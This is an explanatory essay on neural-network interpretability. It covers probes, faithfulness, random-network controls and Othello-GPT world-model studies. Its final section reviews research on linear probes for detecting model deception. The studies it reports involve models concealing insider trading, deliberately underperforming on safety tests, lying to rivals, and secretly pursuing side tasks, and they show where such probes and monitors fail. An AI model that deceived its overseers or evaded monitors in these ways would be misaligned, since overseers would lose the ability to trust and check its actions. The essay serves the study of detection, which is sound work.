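# When a method that works is called interpretable, what has actually been explained?

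## What calling a method interpretable can mean

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write the procedure that fits the weights to training data, but they don't choose the weights themselves, and a modern language model has billions of them. Someone who can see every weight may still not know how the model answers a question.

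Researchers have built many tools to close this gap. Some predict a property of the input from the network's internal state, some change the output by altering that state, and some attach short written descriptions to parts of that state. Researchers call all of these tools interpretable, and they often work, in that the prediction is accurate, the behaviour changes, or the description makes sense to a reader. But a tool can work in these ways without anyone learning how the network does what it does.

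### Activations, directions and interventions

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and passes on a new list. An activation is the list a network holds at one point in its computation for one input, and each entry belongs to one unit, or neuron. Language models cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a list for every token at every layer. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small, the list passed between layers has 768 entries.

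Some units nearly stand for one concept, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that single units often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. So researchers often work with directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector v in the space of activations, usually of length 1. To measure an activation h along it, researchers multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products, which gives v·h. To move the activation along it, they add α times v, which gives h + αv.

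Two common tools follow almost directly from this. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a film review is favourable, from a model's activations. The simplest probes measure the activation along one direction and compare the result with a threshold. To change the model's behaviour, researchers can add a steering vector to its activations while it runs.

Steering and activation patching are both interventions, which are deliberate changes to an activation made to see how the output changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains patching with an example about landmarks. An experimenter runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the model now outputs Paris instead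 of Rome, the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

### Three uses of one word

Sometimes "interpretable" means that a person can read what a method produces, such as a heat map over a photograph or a label like "mentions of Paris". Sometimes it means the method has a predictable effect, as when adding a vector makes a model more polite. Sometimes it means the method yields an account of how the model gets from input to output. A method can have any one of these properties and lack the others.

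The field mostly distinguishes a readable account from a true one using the vocabulary of *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the attached explanation convincing, and assumes it is the model's actual reasoning.

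Asking people to rate explanations cannot show whether an explanation matches the model, since anyone able to judge that would already understand the model. Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs cannot show it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly the ones that drove the model's answer. In fact, it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and they make better decisions even though the highlights have nothing to do with which words the model relied on.

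Conversely, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a faithful circuit can be too large for anyone to understand. A circuit is a set of a network's parts and connections that together produce some behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's steps. They define an explanation E as explanatorily faithful to a model M, over a given distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations sᵢ that E gives for each layer i closely match M's actual activations xᵢ. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts nearly the same wording.

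This standard is demanding. A two-word label supplies no sᵢ, so nobody can assess its explanatory faithfulness until someone turns it into a prediction about activations. Explanations can also meet the standard to different degrees, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier argument that any explanation simpler than the model will go wrong on some input. They wanted researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of waiting for a perfect one.

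Researchers disagree about whether a network contains a single set of steps for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it does, and call the ideal description of a network's learned structure its ur-explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that one of these levels holds the real mechanism, and they see no reason why a network should have one true decomposition either. The dispute matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to explain a model completely. It matters less for catching errors, because an account that implies a unit takes values it never takes is wrong on both views.

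### Four claims about a network

Faithfulness measures the quality of a complete explanation, but most papers report something more partial. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the field with neuroscience, which has had the same problem for longer, and use the comparison to derive principles that together distinguish four claims a result might support.

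The weakest claim is that information can be read from an activation. The usual evidence is a probe that accurately predicts a property on inputs it was not trained on.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. To support it, researchers have to remove or change that information, leaving the rest alone as far as they can, and check that the later computation changes as expected. The difference between containing information and using it also appears in brains. Neuroscientists can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

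Calling a method interpretable can also mean claiming that a component plays a particular role. An intervention that changes behaviour shows that the component matters, but not what it does. When researchers briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing breaks down at once, yet after permanent damage to the same region the song comes back. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so the breakdown was poor evidence about what the region itself does. To support a claim about role, Hu and colleagues want researchers to name the operation in advance and use it to predict where and when an effect should appear, which quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

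The most ambitious claim is about organisation, meaning how the roles fit together into a mechanism. Supporting it usually takes several interventions with different results. For example, when mice are about to make a movement, both halves of a region at the front of the cortex show preparatory activity. Researchers briefly silenced one half, and its activity soon returned to its normal course. When they silenced both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Apparently either half can sustain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one half alone could have revealed.

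A network with three internal units is enough to pull the first two claims apart. Makelov and colleagues built it to show how activation patching can mislead, but it is instructive before anyone patches anything. The network takes in a number x, forms the activation h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Since h₂ is always 0 and h₃ is always x, the output equals the input. For x = 3, the activation is (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3.

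| Unit | Value on input x | Can a probe read x from it? | Output if one adds 1 to it | Output if one sets it to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | yes, exactly | x | x |
| 2 | 0 | no | x + 2 | x |
| 3 | x | yes, exactly | x + 1 | 0 |

A probe on unit 1 recovers the input perfectly, but the network does not use that information. The formula for y does not contain h₁, so changing the value of unit 1 would not change the output.

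Unit 2 is the opposite case. It is 0 on every real input, so it contributes nothing to any answer the network gives by itself. Yet changing it by 1 changes y by 2, compared with 1 for unit 3, so a researcher who ranked the three units by how strongly they steer the network would put unit 2 first. The researcher can detect the problem by setting each unit only to values it takes on real inputs. For unit 2 the only such value is 0, and setting it to 0 changes nothing. Unit 3 passes both tests, because x can be read from it and replacing its value changes the output accordingly.

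The same network shows that an account can have one kind of faithfulness without the other. Suppose someone notices the weight of 2 in the formula and proposes that the network stores half the input in unit 2 and doubles it on the way out. That account predicts every output correctly, since 2 × (x/2) = x, so its behavioural faithfulness is perfect. But it also implies that unit 2 holds 1.5 when the input is 3. Unit 2 actually holds 0, so the account describes the steps incorrectly.

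Makelov and colleagues warn that the tidy division of labour in their example depends on describing the hidden space by these three units. If one rotates the axes, a different direction carries the signal in the same network, and the old carrier is no longer special. In real networks, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. This makes the choice of axes less arbitrary but does not remove Williams and colleagues' worry.

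### The untrained network as a control

Readability has its own weakness, because information may be readable from a network only because it was in the input and nothing along the way destroyed it, as with Unit 1. To test whether a result depends on training, researchers can run the same method on an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. If they get the same finding, it was not about what the model learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation, since otherwise it would count in favour of almost anything.

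The best-known use of this control concerned saliency maps, pictures that mark which pixels of an image most affect a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a class's score would change with a small change in each pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing learned remained. Maps that depend on the model should change as its weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model.

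With some other methods, maps looked similar even when the statistics showed that they had changed. In maps that multiply the gradient by the image itself, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, though the rank correlation with the original map, computed on signed values, dropped to zero almost immediately. The outline came from the photograph, so viewers could not tell from a map's plausibility whether it came from a trained model.

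*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the control depends on the images. In its experiments, the pictures contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures, as did plain gradients. Its maps picked out the relevant object and looked different from those of a random model. So the 2018 result shows only that, on images like the original ones, a crisp outline of the bird is no evidence about the classifier.

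Probes face the same difficulty, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The 2025 paper gives a parallel example using BERT, a Google language model, with random weights. A simple probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted whether they were positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy.

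Even a random network gives each word its own fixed list of numbers, and traces of those lists survive the random layers. A probe can learn which traces tend to go with praise, in which case the learning happens in the probe.

A larger experiment used 1,000 sentences to compare the trained BERT with 100 randomly reset copies. The test counts how many random copies do at least as well as the trained model, adds one, and divides by 101; a small result means that chance is an unlikely explanation. Every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but no layer stood out from the random copies. This doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the later layers showed a clear upward trend and a bigger sample might separate them from the copies. But accuracy well above guessing, which is how such results are usually presented, gave no grounds for saying that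 the model had learned about sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this error an estimand/claim mismatch, in which the experimenter measures how well a probe can decode a concept but makes a claim about whether the network computes it.

Other probes did better on trained networks than on random ones. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better on the middle layers of BERT than on random copies, though by a much smaller margin than over a simple baseline. Another probe, on the small open language model Pythia-160m, predicted a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The random versions of this model kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token, and randomized only the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced that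 to about 38 per cent by the last layer. Trained layers kept it slightly higher, and by the last layer the difference was far too large to be chance. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, a modest addition to what was in the embeddings. Comparisons with random networks cannot show whether the model uses this information when it writes about a city.

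## A probe that reads the board from a game-playing network

To train a probe, researchers freeze the network's weights, run the network on many inputs, and record its activation at one layer for each input. They pair each activation with the correct value of the property they want to read, then fit a classifier to the pairs. A linear probe multiplies the activation h by a matrix W with one row for each possible answer, which gives every answer a score, and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts W until the correct answers tend to score highest, and the researchers report accuracy on activations that they didn't use in training. A non-linear probe is a small neural network with a hidden layer between the activation and the scores, so it can detect combinations of the activation's entries that no weighted sum can express.

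### Control tasks and selectivity

A more powerful probe can find more information in a network's activations, but it can also learn more of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an activation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. High accuracy may then come from what the probe learned rather than what the network learned, as with the film reviews and the random BERT.

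Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task that only the probe can have learned. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 possible tags, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it the same wherever the word appears. Knowing English doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

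They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could have achieved most of its score by memorising words.

Selectivity can also change the outcome of a comparison with an untrained network. Linear probes were about as accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent) as on an untrained version (96.3 per cent), but selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Individual words were harder to identify in the trained layer, yet the probe tagged them just as well, so it must have relied on something besides word identity.

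### Othello-GPT

Probes are hard to test on language because nobody knows exactly what a network ought to represent. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello instead. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour, so a single disc can change colour many times in a game.

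Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, such as D3 followed by C5, and its only task was to predict the next move. It received no rules, no board and no colours. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorisation could not explain this accuracy, because a network trained without the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

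They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best non-linear probes were wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26.2 per cent for the same kind of probe on the same layer of an untrained network. This comparison also answers much of Hewitt and Liang's worry. An untrained network still carries traces of the moves, but the probe could not work out the flips from them, so the trained network must have done much of that computation. Linear probes never had an error rate below 20 per cent, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a non-linear form.

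### Mine and yours

The conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to as much as 99.6 per cent.

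Relabelling can matter so much because a linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from its owner and whose turn it is. Let s be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when s and t have the same sign. Suppose a linear probe on s and t classifies the disc as black when as + bt + c is positive. To get both black cases right, it needs a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. To get both white cases right, it needs a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which gives c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the colour, so the original non-linear probes may have used some of their capacity to translate "mine" into "black", which the network does not need to do.

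Black and white are natural labels for someone watching a game, but a player choosing a legal move only needs to tell their own discs from their opponent's. Nanda and colleagues warn that probing risks "projecting our preconceptions". A failed probe may only mean that the researcher tested for the wrong property.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Even an accurate probe may owe much of its score to easy squares. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this with two reference points. The floor is the accuracy a classifier reaches from a deliberately limited description of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the accuracy that the full input makes possible. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

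U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello, the limited description records whether anyone has played on a square, which player did, and how long ago, but it leaves out every flip. A classifier trained on it labels 80 per cent of squares correctly. The maximum possible accuracy is 100 per cent, because the moves determine the board. The 20-point gap therefore measures how much a probe can gain from information about flips.

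| Probe | Labels | Accuracy | Floor | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 0.74 | 0.80 | −30% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 0.89 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | 0.99 | 0.81 | 92% |

In the first row, U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. (The last percentage comes from unrounded scores.) An accuracy of 0.74 does not show much knowledge of the board beyond which squares are empty. About 46 per cent of the squares in the test are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and tossed a coin for the rest would score 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73.

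Li and colleagues' linear probes had errors of 20 to 23 per cent on the trained network and 27 to 29 per cent on the untrained one, so by that comparison training had clearly helped. But none of these probes did noticeably better than Garg's record of who had played where, and comparing the two networks would not have revealed this.

The middle row needs some care because Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and treats the results as lower bounds. If Li and colleagues' error of 1.7 per cent carried over to this test, their non-linear probe would recover about nine-tenths of the headroom. A poorer description, containing only the move number and the position of the square, lowers the floor to 0.62 and raises the share of headroom that Garg's non-linear probe recovers from 45 to 72 per cent. A figure for recovered headroom is therefore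 meaningful only alongside the description that set the floor. As Garg acknowledges, the figure also doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe recovers.

### Changing the board

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited that representation. They picked one square in a position and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on information that the first edit had not changed. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them.

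The edit reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions, measured against the altered board's legal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. A further 1,000 cases used altered boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have learned its answers from similar games. In those cases, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding one probe direction to the activation at every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

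An edit can change a network's output through a unit that normally does nothing, as with unit 2 in the three-unit network of the previous section. That is unlikely here because the edited directions vary on real games, since the probes read the board from them, and because the rules of Othello determine in advance which predictions should appear and which should vanish. Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and measured the effect on one predicted move. The squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal.

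The edits show less about how the network stores the board. Linear probes treat the board as 192 separate directions, three for each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each state, and combines them by multiplication. It also reached 99 per cent accuracy, with little more than half as many parameters, and edits based on it left almost no errors. The linear directions can be computed from this probe's parameters, so they may be projections of a more structured representation. Both probes pass the reading and editing tests, so those tests cannot show which one better describes how the network stores the board.

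An edit can also succeed without using exactly the right direction. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which players remove enclosed discs instead of flipping them. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from ordinary Othello still altered the variant's board nearly as well as the variant's own directions did.

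### A readable board with no effect

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of the network. Even a single-layer version predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and linear probes could read much of the board from it. But editing the network's representation of the board changed the predictions as it should have only in a four-layer version, not in the single-layer one.

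The eight-layer network showed a similar split between its own layers. Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, even though probe accuracy was close to its peak there, at 99.5 per cent, so accuracy alone was a poor guide to where edits would work.

Both results may have a simple explanation. After a network's last layer, only one weighted sum separates the activation from the predicted moves, and Othello's rules depend on combinations of squares. If the board first becomes readable there, it is too late for the network to apply the rules to it. This also limits what the one-layer result can show, because the network might use some information about the board within its single layer, before the point where the researchers made their edit. Nanda and colleagues also found that they had to edit several layers to change the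 predictions reliably, so an edit to one layer can fail even when the network uses the information.

### Neurons that follow rules

Reading and editing the board do not explain how the network computes the board from the moves, or the next move from the board. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it cannot compute the board by updating it one move at a time, as a person would.

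Telling empty squares from occupied ones is the easiest part of the network's task and the best understood. A square that someone has played on never becomes empty again, so the network only has to collect the moves so far. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer, which carry information from one token to another, do this. The heads' output for a played square points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction. A probe placed right after these heads can already distinguish the two kinds of square with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

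Ownership is harder, and the network seems to rely on many local rules for it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron from earlier work that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron then pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it can be wrong, and other parts of the network have to compensate.

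Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, trees of at most four questions explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for each of 913 neurons out of 2,048. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced rule-like neurons throughout whole layers with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

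A more specific test used the fact that a move can be legal for different reasons. Suppose a tree describes a neuron as active when a diagonal line of discs makes H3 legal. Silencing such neurons should make H3 less likely when only the diagonal makes it legal, and have much less effect when only another line does. For squares away from the centre, silencing the neurons cut the move's probability below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of targeted cases, against 0.76 per cent of control cases. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the figures were 34 and 8 per cent.

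The effect is specific, as expected from the trees, but in most positions the network still predicted the move. Singh and colleagues infer that it has other ways of doing so. Some of the remaining neurons may follow rules too long for a tree of four questions, and others may not follow rules at all.

### What "it has a world model" adds

Researchers often summarise these results by saying that Othello-GPT has a world model. Chawla and colleagues define this as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generates the data. Under that definition, having a world model just means that the board can be read from the network, and the one-layer network arguably has a partial world model that it does not use. Taken literally, the definition would even cover the list of moves, since anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from it, so it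 needs some limit on how much work the reconstruction may take.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats use by the network as part of what makes something a model. It defines Othello-GPT's model as the activation patterns together with the pathways through which they influence the predicted moves. The editing experiments support this stronger reading for the eight-layer network, at least in its middle layers.

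Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for evidence that does not depend on labelled probes. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and searched for linear maps that align one model's activations with another's. In some cases the match was up to 99 per cent accurate without any paired examples. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. The result makes it less likely that the board is an artefact of one network or one set of labels. But the models learned from the same games, so some of the similarity may come from the moves themselves, and aligning two models does not test whether either uses what they share.

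People who say "world model" often also expect the network to be able to apply its knowledge of the board to a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training networks further on small invented tasks. In the simplest version, they assigned 0 or 1 at random to every possible board and gave the network a few examples. A network that generalises by board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers when the boards differ. The Othello networks did this only weakly. They generalised more by the set of legal next moves, so they tended to treat two different boards as alike if both allowed the same moves.

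This result is compatible with the successful edits. A network can use the board to find legal moves but build on the legal moves it has already computed when it learns something new. However, the result means the edits are poor evidence that the network has a general-purpose model of the game.

The first two of the four claims, that the board is readable and that the network uses it to predict moves, have good support in the eight-layer network. The claim about role has partial support. The board representation affects predictions as the rules of Othello require, and some individual neurons respond to the patterns that their trees describe. The claim about organisation does not yet have enough support. If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves, but from about the thirtieth move on, Nanda and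 colleagues often found the reverse. The network was still using the board late in the game, because editing it then changed the predictions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They suspect that the network also has a simpler way to find legal moves, perhaps by checking which squares are empty and what surrounds them.

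## Probes named for truth and deception

The rules of Othello determine who owns each disc, so anyone can check whether a probe for disc ownership is right. Researchers also train probes for truth, lying and deception, but they have no such rules to check these probes against. They disagree about what would count as deception by a language model, and a probe's name comes mostly from the labels in its training data.

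### Training on an instruction

Much of the recent work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how one of its probes was trained. Goldowsky-Dill's team inserted simple statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, into a chat as if the model had written them. Each statement appeared once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The team recorded the activation at every token of the statement except the last five, so the recorded text usually ends before it states anything true or false. They then trained a linear probe to predict which instruction preceded the statement.

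The model tells no lies in this training data. Both copies contain the same words, and the label records only the instruction. Yet the probe did well on much richer cases, including some in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety test. Researchers usually score such probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower figure means that the probe tends to score honest examples above deceptive ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the 2025 probes reached 0.96 to 0.999.

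To find out why these scores vary, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They varied the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer, 2.5 per cent for the facts and 0.6 per cent for the tokens. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0 per cent.

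The figures don't establish Natarajan and colleagues' conclusion that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than particular content. Every fact appears with both instructions, so the facts cannot help predict the label, and changing them should matter little whatever the probe learns. The instruction pair, however, defines the label. The safer conclusion is that changing the wording can produce a quite different probe under the same name.

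The original wording also gave very uneven results. On Gemma it scored 0.984 on one collection of lies but 0.374 on another, in which prompts press the model to contradict well-known facts. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson gave a truthful answer about software faults in the 737 MAX, and the probe marked it as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to truth-telling when the role calls for a lie, which would mean that it responds partly to disobedience.

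### Honest texts that look deceptive

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the instruction probe and a second 2025 probe, trained on role-play scenes in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth. Their test texts looked deceptive but fooled nobody. In them, the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of giving only wrong answers, or reciting a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal. Both probes wrongly flagged 87 to 100 per cent of these texts as deceptive.

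The probes raised an alarm on fewer than 36 per cent of texts in which the model paraphrased a liar's line or translated it into Spanish. A paraphrase keeps the lie, so false content alone can't explain the alarms. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs, the role-play probe raised an alarm on 96 per cent of the texts and the instruction probe on 4 per cent, so two probes for "deception" disagreed on at least 92 per cent of these texts.

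### Two labels that always agree

Jayabahu reproduces the underlying problem in a game small enough to work through by hand. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. A model that plays well gives an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model is honest.

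| Listener | True bit | Answer the game calls for | Output of a probe that reads the true bit | Output of a probe that reads the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the two ally rows, the true bit and the answer are always equal, so training on either label produces the same probe. Testing it on held-out ally trials cannot show which of the two it tracks, because the labels agree there too. In the two rival rows, the labels are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC on rival trials is *a* when scored against the true bit, it is 1 − *a* when scored against the answer.

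Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma 2 9B model for playing this game until it answered every rival falsely. On rival trials, the final-layer probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit and 0.994 for the model's answer. A second probe, trained on ally and rival trials together, recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. Someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might instead conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

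The second probe cannot have computed the bit from the answer and the listener alone, for the same reason that a linear probe cannot compute a disc's colour from its owner and whose turn it is. However, it had about twice as many training examples, and it may be reading a stored copy of the bit, which appears in the prompt. Jayabahu also tested an instructed model that had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In that model, the second probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. Direct copying would not explain this result, though that model deceived rivals less consistently.

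Jayabahu does not claim that this confound caused the failures of earlier probes, but instruction pairs can create a similar confound. If a model always lies when told to and never otherwise, the labels "received the deceptive instruction" and "lied" apply to exactly the same responses.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found this kind of overlap in role-play. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a Victorian who blames disease on bad air. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, even when it fits the character. (One could object that a flat-earther who denies that the Earth is round isn't lying.)

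On Llama 3.3 70B, the 2025 instruction probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.862. But the true answers all came after the assistant's instruction, and the false ones all came after a character's. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the character's instruction, the instruction probe's AUROC fell to 0.438, and the role-play probe's fell from 0.941 to 0.819.

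They also tested whether probes distinguish truth from obedience to instructions. One question asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the possible answers were "(13)", which is correct but not in square brackets, and "[11]", which is in square brackets but wrong. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on such pairs, and the exception had ranked answers in the wrong order in the first test with characters.

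Von Klinski and colleagues got better results by changing the training data. They trained a new probe on simple facts and added cases in which following the instructions means giving the wrong answer, so that the true answer was not always the obedient one. The new probe scored 0.976 when both the true and false answers followed the character's instruction. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe passed their tests for obedience and two other confounds almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's instruction.

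### A detector under the wrong name

An engineer who only wants an alarm for sabotage may not care what the detector measures. The engineer needs to know how often it misses sabotage and how often it raises a false alarm. If both rates are low enough, the detector is worth having.

The best evidence for this view comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They aim to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, and avoid calling this target "deception". They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Some agents also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each tool call, the researchers inserted a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores for inserted answers of "No"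 and "Yes". If the agent had begun the side task, the inserted "No" would be a lie, so the agent didn't have to produce one itself.

The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored the agent's actions as text. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe on the largest Qwen model, from Alibaba, caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3. The probes were trained mostly on artificial conversations, so they worked in a context very different from most of their training data.

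That success doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, as two of Jayabahu's probes on Llama 3.1 8B show. Jayabahu fitted one under the prompt wording used in the test and the other under a different wording. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but when tested on the same set of rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Their error rates on honest examples gave no reason to prefer either. To predict which would work on rivals, a researcher would have needed to know what each probe measured, so whether a probe's name is accurate matters again when it is used in a new setting.

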